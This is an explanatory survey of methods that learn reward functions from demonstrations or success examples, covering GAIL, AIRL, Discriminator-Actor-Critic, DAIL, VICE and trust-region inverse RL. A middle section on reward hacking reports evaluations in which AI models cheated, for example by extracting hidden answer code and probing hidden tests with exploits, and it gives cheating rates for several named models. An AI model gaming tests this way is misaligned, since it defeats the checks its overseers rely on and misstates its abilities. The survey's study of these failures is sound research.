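# Learning task specifications from imagined goals and adversarially induced rewards

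## Why tasks are specified by examples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone has to decide what earns the reward. The rules determine this in chess, but there is no ready formula for tidying a room or arranging objects into a shape, so researchers have looked for ways to have the agent learn the reward. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish examples of the task from the agent's own behaviour, and to compute the reward from the classifier's output. Another is to let the agent imagine goals, practise reaching them and score itself by a learned measure of closeness to the goal. Either way, the agent needs a task specification, something that determines which outcomes or behaviour count as doing the task.

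In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) discuss the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", given to an agent that picks up and moves coloured blocks in a small grid world. They show four finished grids that all satisfy the instruction, although the L differs in position and orientation and irrelevant blue blocks are scattered in different places. A programmed reward would have to accept these four and every other valid arrangement, and reject everything else. The grid world has 36 instructions of this kind, which together have about 390 million correct end states.

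Bahdanau and colleagues concede that writing such a program is tedious but possible, but they worry about what happens as the language grows. Rewarding any sentence a person might say would require a program that understands natural language, including its ambiguities. Even their simplest instructions were ambiguous. For example, they had to decide whether a block at the top right of the grid is "above" one at the bottom left. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to count only the square immediately above.

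### States, rewards and goals

A state is the situation at a given step, which in the block world is an image of the grid with the agent and all the blocks. An action is one thing the agent can do next, such as moving one square left or picking up a block. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "when carrying a red block beside an unfinished L, drop it in the gap". The reward is the number the agent receives at each step, which is 1 if the red blocks form an L and 0 otherwise.

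An agent should finish the L sooner rather than later, so the quantity it tries to maximise is the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards weigh less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Bahdanau and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward of 1 adds about 0.91 to the return at the tenth step and about 0.75 at the thirtieth, where their episodes end. Because both the world and the policy can be random, the goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π).

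An agent that has to build both circles and Ls needs a reward that depends on the goal as well as the state. This goal-conditioned reward is usually written r(s, g), where s is the state and g is the goal. For a grid with a finished red L, the reward is 1 if g is "build an L-like shape from red blocks" and 0 if g is an instruction to build a circle. Here g is a sentence, but it could also be a photograph of the desired arrangement.

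Outside a grid world, even a simple reward rule can be hard to compute. A robot with a camera receives pixels, so a rule such as "1 if the cup is on the shelf" requires a program that finds cups and shelves in those pixels. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, note that practitioners often use motion capture or purpose-built vision systems just to compute the reward. They also note that a robot vacuum cleaner receives no direct signal that the room is clean and has to estimate this from its observations.

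### When the reward is wrong

The vacuum cleaner is also the standard example of a badly written reward. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig consider judging the machine by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The machine could then score very well by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it all on the floor and cleaning it up again. They suggest instead giving one point for each clean square at each time step. They add that even this reward may not distinguish a machine that does a mediocre job all day from one that cleans energetically between long breaks, because both may achieve the same average.

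Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward used in training without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, and distinguishes gaming the training signal from breaking out of constraints that the developers believed the environment imposed. In its household example of gaming the training signal, a robot that has to minimise visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

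Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let P be the proxy, the reward that the agent trains on, and R the true reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants. Write J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under P. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

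J(π, P) > J(π′, P) and J(π, R) < J(π′, R).

Moving from π′ to π raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. Almost every proxy allows such a move. Expected return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward is weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and unless two reward functions share the same direction, some change in the visits will raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that, over all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) spells out the trivial exception of a proxy that equals the true reward up to scaling.

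A designer can use this strict criterion to establish that a bad trade exists somewhere among the policies, but not whether training will find it or how much harm it would do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict but still treats it as canonical. *Correlated Proxies* goes further, arguing that a useful definition should exclude proxies that never had anything to do with the task and specify how low the true reward must fall before the behavior counts as hacking.

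Stronger systems have made it easier to see that a model can score well without doing the task as intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an OpenAI model and published the results in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026). The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had run on the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

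The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how cheating is counted. It is 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's normal rule, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Dropping the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remains for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The case falls outside the definition of reward hacking given above, since these are test scores and not training rewards. But the fault is of the same kind, because a model could earn credit from the checker without solving the task as set.

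In later tests, the frequency of such behaviour ranged from rare to routine. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11% and Grok had one of 78%. The security company Gray Swan found rates of 4.1% for the same Claude model and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Claude's differing results show that these rates depend on the test as well as the model.

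Coding tasks at least have a checker. In November 2026, METR revised its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding longer and more open-ended tasks. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that a machine can check, and describes the method as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In such work, a designer lacks even an unreliable checker.

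### Learning the reward

If nobody can write the reward, one can try to infer it from what people do. This is inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. Instead of looking for good behaviour under a given reward, it starts from an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward r under which no other policy would have earned a higher expected return. Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere does, because every policy is then equally good. Or suppose a person carries a red block around some blue ones to finish an L. A reward with a penalty for touching blue blocks fits this behaviour, but so does a reward without one if the route happened to be the shortest free path. Any practical method therefore has to add an assumption to choose among the possible rewards.

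The other ingredient is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other, originally to produce realistic images. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images and the generator's output, and for each image x it gives the probability D(x) that x is real. Its training penalises it by −log D(x) when x is real and by −log(1 − D(x)) when x came from the generator, so confident mistakes cost the most. The generator meanwhile changes its output so as to push D up. If the generator stood still, the best possible discriminator would be

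D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)),

where the two p's are the probabilities of x among the real images and in the generator's output. An image three times as common among the real ones gets 0.75. Once the generator has matched the real images exactly, D is one half everywhere.

This setup can be used to learn tasks if a policy replaces the generator and examples of the task replace the real images. D then gives the probability that its input came from the examples rather than the agent, and a reward computed from D is called an induced reward. This removes the need for a reward formula but still leaves room for hacking. Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit a classifier just as it can exploit a reward that a person designed.

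### What a person can supply

Which method makes sense depends largely on what evidence about the task a practitioner can get hold of.

The richest kind of example is a full demonstration, a recording of someone doing the task, with the states and usually the actions. It requires a person who knows how to do the task. If the method copies actions, that person and the agent must also move in comparable ways, and Bahdanau and colleagues point out that they may not. A demonstration doesn't show which parts of the recording belong to the task and which are the demonstrator's habits, as with the detour around the blue blocks.

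Success examples are easier to supply than demonstrations. Each shows a state in which the task is already done, such as a picture of a finished L, without the steps that led to it. The person who supplies it need not know how to build the L. But a set of finished Ls contains no failures, and Fu and colleagues observe that it is then unclear which states a plain classifier should learn to reject. The pictures also don't show what the agent must leave alone while it works. An agent that wrecked a neighbouring structure to get red blocks would produce the same picture if that structure was outside the frame.

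To train one agent to do many tasks, a practitioner can pair each instruction with examples of success, such as a sentence about a red L with several images of red Ls. Bahdanau and colleagues, whose AGILE system learns from such pairs, suggest that people could find or label suitable images. The pairs define the words only for the cases they cover. If every example of "above" shows two touching blocks, the examples don't show whether the word also applies when there is a gap between them.

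Sometimes an agent has only its own experience to learn from, in the form of the states it has visited. It can still practise by setting itself goals that a model has imagined from those states. From this experience it can learn some of what it can reach, but not which reachable states anybody wants. Letting an agent judge its own success is also risky. *Intelligent Agents* describes the extreme case, in which an agent whose performance is measured by its own opinion could achieve perfection by deluding itself.

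These kinds of evidence differ in how far they separate what should be done from how to do it, and a success example shows only what should be done. Bahdanau and colleagues want this separation because they expect knowledge of what an instruction means to transfer to new circumstances better than knowledge of how to carry it out. For example, if some of the red blocks became too heavy to move, the definition of an L would not change, but the moves that used to produce one might no longer work. Russell and Norvig similarly recommend measuring what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

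For some tasks, however, the agent's behaviour matters throughout, not only at the end. Balancing on a unicycle has no finished state to photograph, because the rider must stay up at every moment. A taxi ride should be safe, legal and comfortable as well as end at the right address, but a picture of the passenger outside the right house shows only where the ride ended. To specify tasks like these, a practitioner needs to show the whole behaviour, and a demonstration is the most direct way to do that.

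## Turning demonstrations into a reward

The most direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict the expert's action from the state, as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. The method needs no reward and no practice, but its errors compound. If a cloned policy lets a unicycle lean slightly too far, the unicycle soon reaches a tilt that the expert never allowed, and the policy has no recorded example of how to recover.

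Inverse reinforcement learning suffers less from this problem because it learns a reward that ranks whole sequences of actions rather than single steps. In 2016, however, many of its algorithms had to run reinforcement learning again each time they adjusted the reward, which took a lot of computation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed alternating small updates to a discriminator and the policy. This method, GAIL, became the standard starting point for learning from demonstrations with a discriminator.

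### The GAIL loop

GAIL takes a set of demonstrations and cuts them into pairs, each consisting of a state s and the action a that the expert took there. The policy and the discriminator start with random weights. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs. These recorded runs are the rollouts.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that D(s, a) rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the policy's pairs.
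3. Score every pair in the rollouts with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Adjust the policy to raise its expected return under these scores.

If the discriminator gives a pair a 0.9 probability of coming from the expert, the pair's reward is 2.30. If the probability is 0.1, the reward is 0.11. Ho and Ermon instead define D as the probability that a pair came from the agent and have the policy minimise log D, which is equivalent. For the last step, they use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The limit matters because a small batch of rollouts gives only a noisy estimate of which way to move.

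The scores change during training because the discriminator trains on new rollouts in each round. A pair that received a high reward early on may receive a lower one once the policy produces it as often as the expert does.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a three-dimensional humanoid move. They used each task's ground-truth cost to train an expert and to grade the imitators, but not to train the imitators. A single demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy gets zero, even with the smallest datasets. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on Reacher, needing fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

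GAIL needed fewer demonstrations but much more practice. It took about as many interactions with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true cost. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reported in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this could mean up to 25 million steps, on tasks where 200 recorded expert steps were enough to learn from. That much practice is feasible in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

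### What the discriminator measures

A short calculation shows what the reward in this loop depends on. Let p_expert(s, a) be the expert's visitation distribution, the frequency with which the expert meets state s and takes action a there, and let p_policy(s, a) be the same for the current policy. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both kinds of data, its average training score on one pair is proportional to

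p_expert log D + p_policy log(1 − D).

The discriminator tries to make this as large as possible. The slope with respect to D is p_expert/D − p_policy/(1 − D), and it reaches zero when

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_policy).

This is the formula for the best image discriminator, with visits in place of images. Dividing D by 1 − D gives

D / (1 − D) = p_expert / p_policy.

A well-trained discriminator therefore encodes the ratio of the expert's visitation distribution to the policy's. Suppose a state-action pair makes up 0.30 of the expert's visits and 0.10 of the policy's. Then D is 0.75 and the ratio is 3. If the policy comes to visit the pair more often, so that its share rises to 0.30, D falls to 0.5 and the ratio to 1, although the action is as useful as before.

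The ratio contains no information about why the expert visits a pair, so the agent also earns reward for copying habits such as the detour around the blue blocks. A discriminator may also rely on features unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in the recordings.

Ho and Ermon show that, with the best possible discriminator in every round, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two visitation distributions. This divergence measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two, and it is zero only when they are identical. Matching the recorded frequencies exactly would be undesirable, because the policy could then never enter a state missing from the demonstrations. In a large environment, a few demonstrations leave almost every state-action pair with a recorded frequency of zero. GAIL relies on the discriminator network giving similar outputs for similar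 pairs to fill these gaps.

### Rewards that lengthen or shorten the episode

There are several ways to turn D into a number for the policy to maximise. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), other implementations use log D, and a third formula takes the difference log D − log(1 − D), which is simply the logarithm of the visitation ratio. All three rise with D, so they agree on which of two pairs looks more like the expert. They disagree about whether an ordinary step is worth taking at all:

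| Reward | One step at D = 0.75 | One step at D = 0.5 | Five steps at D = 0.5 | Ten steps at D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.29 | −0.69 | −3.47 | −6.93 |
| −log(1 − D) | 1.39 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 6.93 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns compare a five-step episode with a ten-step one, without discounting, when the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert. The reward for each step is negative under log D, so the agent does better to end the episode early, but positive under −log(1 − D), so it does better to keep going. These preferences come from the zero reward the agent receives once the episode is over, not from the demonstrations. Zero is the highest possible reward under log D and the lowest under −log(1 − D).

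Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the exploit with a world of three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. An optimal discriminator for this looping agent gives 0.5 to the move from 1 to 2, two thirds to the move into the goal and zero to the step back. GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the loop has a return of 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives zero to the step back, which the expert never takes, but the agent still gains from it because it can then collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 again.

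The same bias can make a useless reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair and trained an agent on the resulting constant reward in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Staying upright earns points in Hopper, and a positive constant reward also encourages it. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the demonstrations.

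The difference formula gives zero reward when the agent matches the demonstrations perfectly. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so the reward is negative. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.20 per step, and the agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode early instead of learning to imitate.

To correct the bias, Kostrikov and colleagues add an extra state to every finished episode, which marks that the episode is over and which the agent never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other, and the agent receives the resulting reward for every step it would have spent there. Ending early therefore earns a high reward if the expert also finishes early, and a low one if the expert keeps going. When the agent matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's reward is 0.69 per step both before and after the end, so with a discount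 factor of 0.99 the five-step and ten-step episodes both have a return of about 69.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. The agent trained on GAIL's uncorrected reward failed completely, while the one trained on the corrected reward learned quickly. Their full algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, also trains on stored experience from older policies, which reduced the practice it needed by a factor of 10 on average.

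### Many rewards for the same behaviour

A designer may want to reuse the learned reward, for example to train a new robot or to retrain the old one after someone moves the furniture. GAIL's discriminator can't be used for this because D is 0.5 everywhere when training succeeds, and a constant reward doesn't specify a task.

Even a method that does produce a lasting reward has to choose among many that fit the demonstrations equally well. Andrew Ng and colleagues described one large family of them in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a to

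r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the added terms cancel. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the next step subtracts it. Over an endless run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot influence where it starts. Without discounting, an agent that loops back to its starting state collects no net shaping reward, unlike in the three-state world.

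For example, suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the right end, with no discounting. If Φ is minus the number of squares to the goal, the shaping adds 1 for every step to the right and subtracts 1 for every step to the left. Any route to the goal from four squares away therefore collects exactly 4 in shaping, even if it wanders. The shaped reward is easier to learn from because it gives immediate feedback, but nobody could tell from an optimal agent's behaviour which of the two rewards it was following.

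The difference shows only when the environment changes. Suppose the learned reward depends on state and action, and the shaping has turned into the rule "pressing right earns 1". If someone then swaps the left and right controls, an agent trained on this reward will keep pressing right and move away from the goal, still earning 1 per press even after it reaches the far wall. The original reward, 1 for reaching the goal, would still describe the task correctly.

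### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to recover a reward that survives such changes. Their method, AIRL, keeps GAIL's loop but gives the discriminator a fixed form,

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. The program already knows this probability and fills it in, so only f has to be learned. With the difference formula as the reward, the logarithms simplify to

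log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

The policy therefore maximises f plus a bonus for actions it rarely takes, which keeps its behaviour varied. When the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5, f must equal the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it doesn't become constant.

That solves the problem of the vanishing reward but not the problem of the swapped controls. The logarithm of the expert's action probability is also the advantage of the action, a measure of how much better it is than the alternatives in that state, given how this particular environment works. Retraining an agent on it mostly reproduces the expert's old moves. Fu, Luo and Levine therefore split f into two learned functions:

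f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb whatever depends on how the environment works. The other term, g, takes only the state as input, not the action. After training, one discards h and keeps g as the reward.

Two theorems support this design. A learned reward is "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows from an action. The first theorem shows that a reward must depend only on the state to be disentangled for all dynamics. The second shows that a state-only learned reward is disentangled if the true reward also depends only on the state, the learned reward produces an optimal policy in the training environment, and that environment satisfies what the paper calls the decomposability condition. This condition requires that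 all states be linked, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The condition excludes some simple environments. Suppose the rules force an agent to alternate between a red room and a blue room. No state leads to both, so the two rooms are not linked. With a discount factor of 0.99, one can add 0.99 to the reward of every state in the red room and subtract 1 from every state in the blue room. In a run that starts in the red room, the discounted loss of 1 at the next step cancels each gain of 0.99, so the changes total zero and don't affect the agent's choices. But if a later change allows the agent to stay in the red room, it can collect an extra 0.99 at every step by staying there. Letting the agent stay where it is during training would have linked the rooms and ruled out this reward.

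When the dynamics are random, even the full list of conditions does not guarantee that the learned reward will transfer. In an environment where the next state is drawn at random from all states, whatever the agent does, every state is linked to every other. Yet all policies are equally good under any state-only reward, including the true reward with its sign reversed. Demonstrations there give no information about the task, so a reward that fits them may not transfer to any other environment. The paper's more specific result avoids this problem by assuming deterministic dynamics, in which taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Under that assumption, g recovers the true state-only reward up to a constant, and h recovers the value of each state, which is the return an optimal agent can expect from it.

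#### The transfer experiments

Fu, Luo and Levine first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent retrained on it after the dynamics changed behaved optimally. When the learned reward depended on both state and action, AIRL recovered a shaped reward instead, and the retrained agent did only slightly better than a random one.

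In a larger experiment, a simulated point had to reach a goal in a maze where a wall blocked the direct route. The open path went around the left side during training and around the right side during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on state-action rewards tried to take the old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's policy, transferred without retraining, scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator judges entire runs rather than single steps, scored −40.2 with a state-action reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

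The other large test changed the agent's body. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, after which the experimenters shrank and disabled two of its legs. The figures are mean scores over five runs:

| Method on the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
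| GAIL, transferred policy | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its two remaining legs, a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations. This is good evidence that the reward captured something about moving forwards and not only the demonstrated gait. But it fell far short of recovering the task, since the ant scored about two fifths of what an ant with the same body scored when trained on the true reward.

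Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner tested without changing the environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward but only 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with the expert's 1,811.2. A state-only reward cannot penalize wasteful movements or actions that leave no visible trace, so it suits tasks that a person could judge from the situation alone. For the taxi ride, it could express that the car should stay in its lane if the state includes the car's position, but it could express that the driver should brake gently only if the designer had also included acceleration.

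AIRL's reward may therefore not transfer in general, because the guarantee depends on facts about the true reward and the dynamics that a practitioner usually can't check. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) raise a further objection to adversarial methods in general. The discriminator compares the expert only with the latest policy, so its output is a local correction for the next update. The training loop doesn't ensure that the intermediate policy is optimal for the intermediate reward, and they attribute the methods' instability to this mismatch.

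### A reward formula found by search

Most later attempts to stabilise adversarial imitation changed how the discriminator trains. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) instead searched for a better formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward.

They started from four formulas that people had designed, including the three compared above. In each round a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of formulas with their results and wrote new ones as short programs. The researchers then trained a policy with each candidate and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's, which is roughly the effort it would take to move one cloud of state-action pairs on to the other. The best candidates went into the next round. The search tried 200 formulas in three hours on a miniature version of the video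 game Space Invaders. With x standing for the logarithm of the visitation ratio, the winner was

r(x) = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1).

In terms of the discriminator's output D, the reward is D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²), which always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.68 at D = 0.75, 0.25 at D = 0.5, and 0.025 at D = 0.25.

Chirra and colleagues attribute the new formula's success to this steep drop. In their training runs, most of the agent's state-action pairs had an x between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching to about −2, which they identify with nearly random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.13, which is 18% of its reward for a perfect match. The new formula gives 0.002, less than 1% of its reward for a perfect match, so the agent gains almost nothing from acting nearly at random. Two simpler S-shaped formulas that drop less steeply did worse.

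On Space Invaders, the resulting method, DAIL, reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on the other miniature games, Asterix and Breakout. On a set of simulated robots, it did better on most summary measures, although AIRL's formula had a slightly higher median. DAIL's advantage depends partly on how the discriminator is kept from overfitting. With the researchers' usual method for this, DAIL averaged 0.85 across the three games and GAIL averaged 0.73, but without any such method GAIL scored higher, averaging 0.85 to DAIL's 0.80.

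Because the new reward is never negative, it has the same bias towards long episodes as GAIL's. At a perfect match, an agent earns 2.5 over ten steps and 1.25 over five. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this as a fault, because the robot tasks all ran for a fixed 1,000 steps and staying alive in the games generally gives a player more time to score. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the formulas with mostly negative rewards did badly in the games because they encouraged agents to end the episode early. Some of DAIL's lead in the games may therefore come from its bias towards long episodes, which could do harm on a task like reaching a block as fast as possible. The formula also lacks the theoretical backing of the older ones, since it doesn't correspond to any standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

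In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) still reward the policy with AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), but they compute D from a generative model that learns what expert pairs and agent pairs look like. Since this reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations, the generative model also proposes an expert-like action in every state the policy visits, and training pulls the policy towards that action. They report better results than strong competing methods on six robot benchmarks, and found that neither the reward nor this guidance worked comparably well alone.

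### Inverse reinforcement learning without the adversarial loop

Diwan and colleagues return to the older approach that GAIL had replaced. In its classical form, described in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the goal or the number of blocks touched. The algorithm finds the best policy for the current reward, with a bonus for varied behaviour, and compares how much of each feature the policy and the expert accumulate. If the expert touches more red blocks than the policy, the algorithm raises the weight on touching red blocks. Each policy is optimal for its reward, and the match to the expert improves steadily. However, every small change in the weights requires a complete run of reinforcement learning.

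*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the steady improvement and avoids most of the cost. Each round begins with a policy that is optimal for the current reward. The algorithm runs this policy, estimates the visitation ratio from the rollouts and the demonstrations, and proposes a new reward:

proposed reward = (1 − ε) · old reward + ε · β · log(p_expert / p_policy).

Here ε is the step size, and β determines how much matching the expert counts relative to varied behaviour. Unlike GAIL, which scores the policy with the latest discriminator alone, this rule keeps the old reward and corrects it.

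The algorithm next improves the policy under the proposed reward, but only within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may depart from the old one. The result is not yet the best policy for the proposed reward. Diwan and colleagues prove, however, that it is the best policy for a more modest change of reward in the same direction, with the smaller step

ε_small = ε / (1 + η).

η measures how strongly the limit held the policy back, and is zero if the limit made no difference. The algorithm then replaces the proposed reward with one computed from a smaller step. If ε is 0.5 and η is 4, the corrected step is 0.1. For a pair with an old reward of 1 and a scaled log ratio of 3, the proposed reward would be 2.0 and the corrected reward 1.2. The next round again begins with a policy that is optimal for its reward, without a full run of reinforcement learning.

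Potential-based shaping explains why this works. Keeping the new policy close to the old one has the same effect as mixing the logarithm of the old policy's action probabilities into the reward. Since the old policy was optimal for the old reward, that logarithm equals the old reward plus a shaping term, which doesn't change the best policy. Limiting the policy therefore has the same effect as mixing some of the old reward into the proposed reward, which is the same as taking a smaller step toward the proposed reward.

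The reward also doesn't flatten out as the policy approaches the expert. At the end of training, it equals β times the logarithm of the remaining visitation ratio. If β is 100, a 1% difference in how often the expert and the policy visit a pair still gives a reward of about 1.

Diwan and colleagues compared their algorithm with earlier imitation methods, including GAIL and AIRL, on several difficult control tasks. They report an aggregate score 2.4 times that of the best earlier methods, averaging only the middle half of the results. They also report that the learned rewards still worked after the dynamics changed. The guarantee of steady improvement assumes an exact visitation ratio and an exactly optimal policy within the trust region, but on continuous control tasks the algorithm has to estimate the ratio from samples. The algorithm also does not determine the reward uniquely. In a grid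 world where the true reward was known, it recovered the expert's policy exactly, but its reward differed from the true one, though only in how it divided credit among the steps.

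## Turning examples of finished tasks into a reward

The methods described so far need recordings of someone performing the task, whereas success examples show only the finished result. A photograph of a tidy shelf doesn't show whether the shelf has to stay tidy or only be tidy once. A classifier also has to learn from failures, which success examples don't include. Researchers have taken these failures from random behaviour, the agent's latest attempts and, more recently, altered recordings of successes. This choice has greatly affected how well the resulting rewards work.

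### Choosing when an event should happen

In variational inverse control with events (VICE), Fu and colleagues describe a task by an event, such as "the block is on the target", which either happens at a given step or doesn't. If p(s, a) is the probability of the event when the agent takes action a in state s, the reward is

r(s, a) = log p(s, a).

An event that is certain therefore gives a reward of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 gives −4.61. This form doesn't limit what a designer can express, because subtracting a constant from any bounded reward can bring its maximum down to zero. The agent also needs only an estimate of the event's probability and never has to observe the event itself.

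The designer also chooses a query, which specifies when the event should happen. The ALL query requires the event at every step, as in balancing on a unicycle or driving without a collision. The AT query requires it at one chosen step, such as the end of the episode. The ANY query requires it at least once. Fu and colleagues expect ANY to be the most widely useful, because people who want an agent to reach a goal often don't care exactly when it gets there.

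Suppose an agent has three steps to hit a target with a ball. Under plan A, it throws at every step from where it stands, with a 0.2 probability of hitting each time. Under plan B, it spends two steps walking closer and then throws once, with a 0.7 probability of hitting.

| Plan | Event probability at steps 1, 2 and 3 | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.488 |
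| B | 0, 0, 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The ANY figure for plan A is one minus the probability of three misses, 1 − 0.8³. For the same event, an agent chooses plan B under the ANY query and plan A under the ALL query. ALL rules out plan B because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no later hit can offset.

In a longer task the agent can't list every plan, so it works backwards from the end of the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability that the rest of the episode satisfies the query if the agent takes action a in state s. Let V(s′) be the corresponding quantity for the next state s′, taken over all the actions available there, and let E stand for the average over possible next states. For the ALL query,

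Q(s, a) = log p(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)].

The event has to happen now and at every later step, so the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. The AT query uses the same equation but includes the first term only at the chosen step. For the ANY query,

Q(s, a) = log( p(s, a) + (1 − p(s, a)) · E[exp V(s′)] ).

Here the event can happen now, or it can fail to happen now and happen later. For plan A, the probability of a hit is 0.2 at the last step. From the second step it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and from the first it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.488, as in the table.

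When outcomes are partly random, these equations favour risky plans, because reasoning backwards from success also assumes good luck. Fu and colleagues therefore train their agents on a corrected objective that keeps the environment's rules fixed and varies only the policy. Under this objective, the ALL query amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward log p and a bonus for varied behaviour. Like log D, this reward is never positive, so it can encourage an agent to end the episode early.

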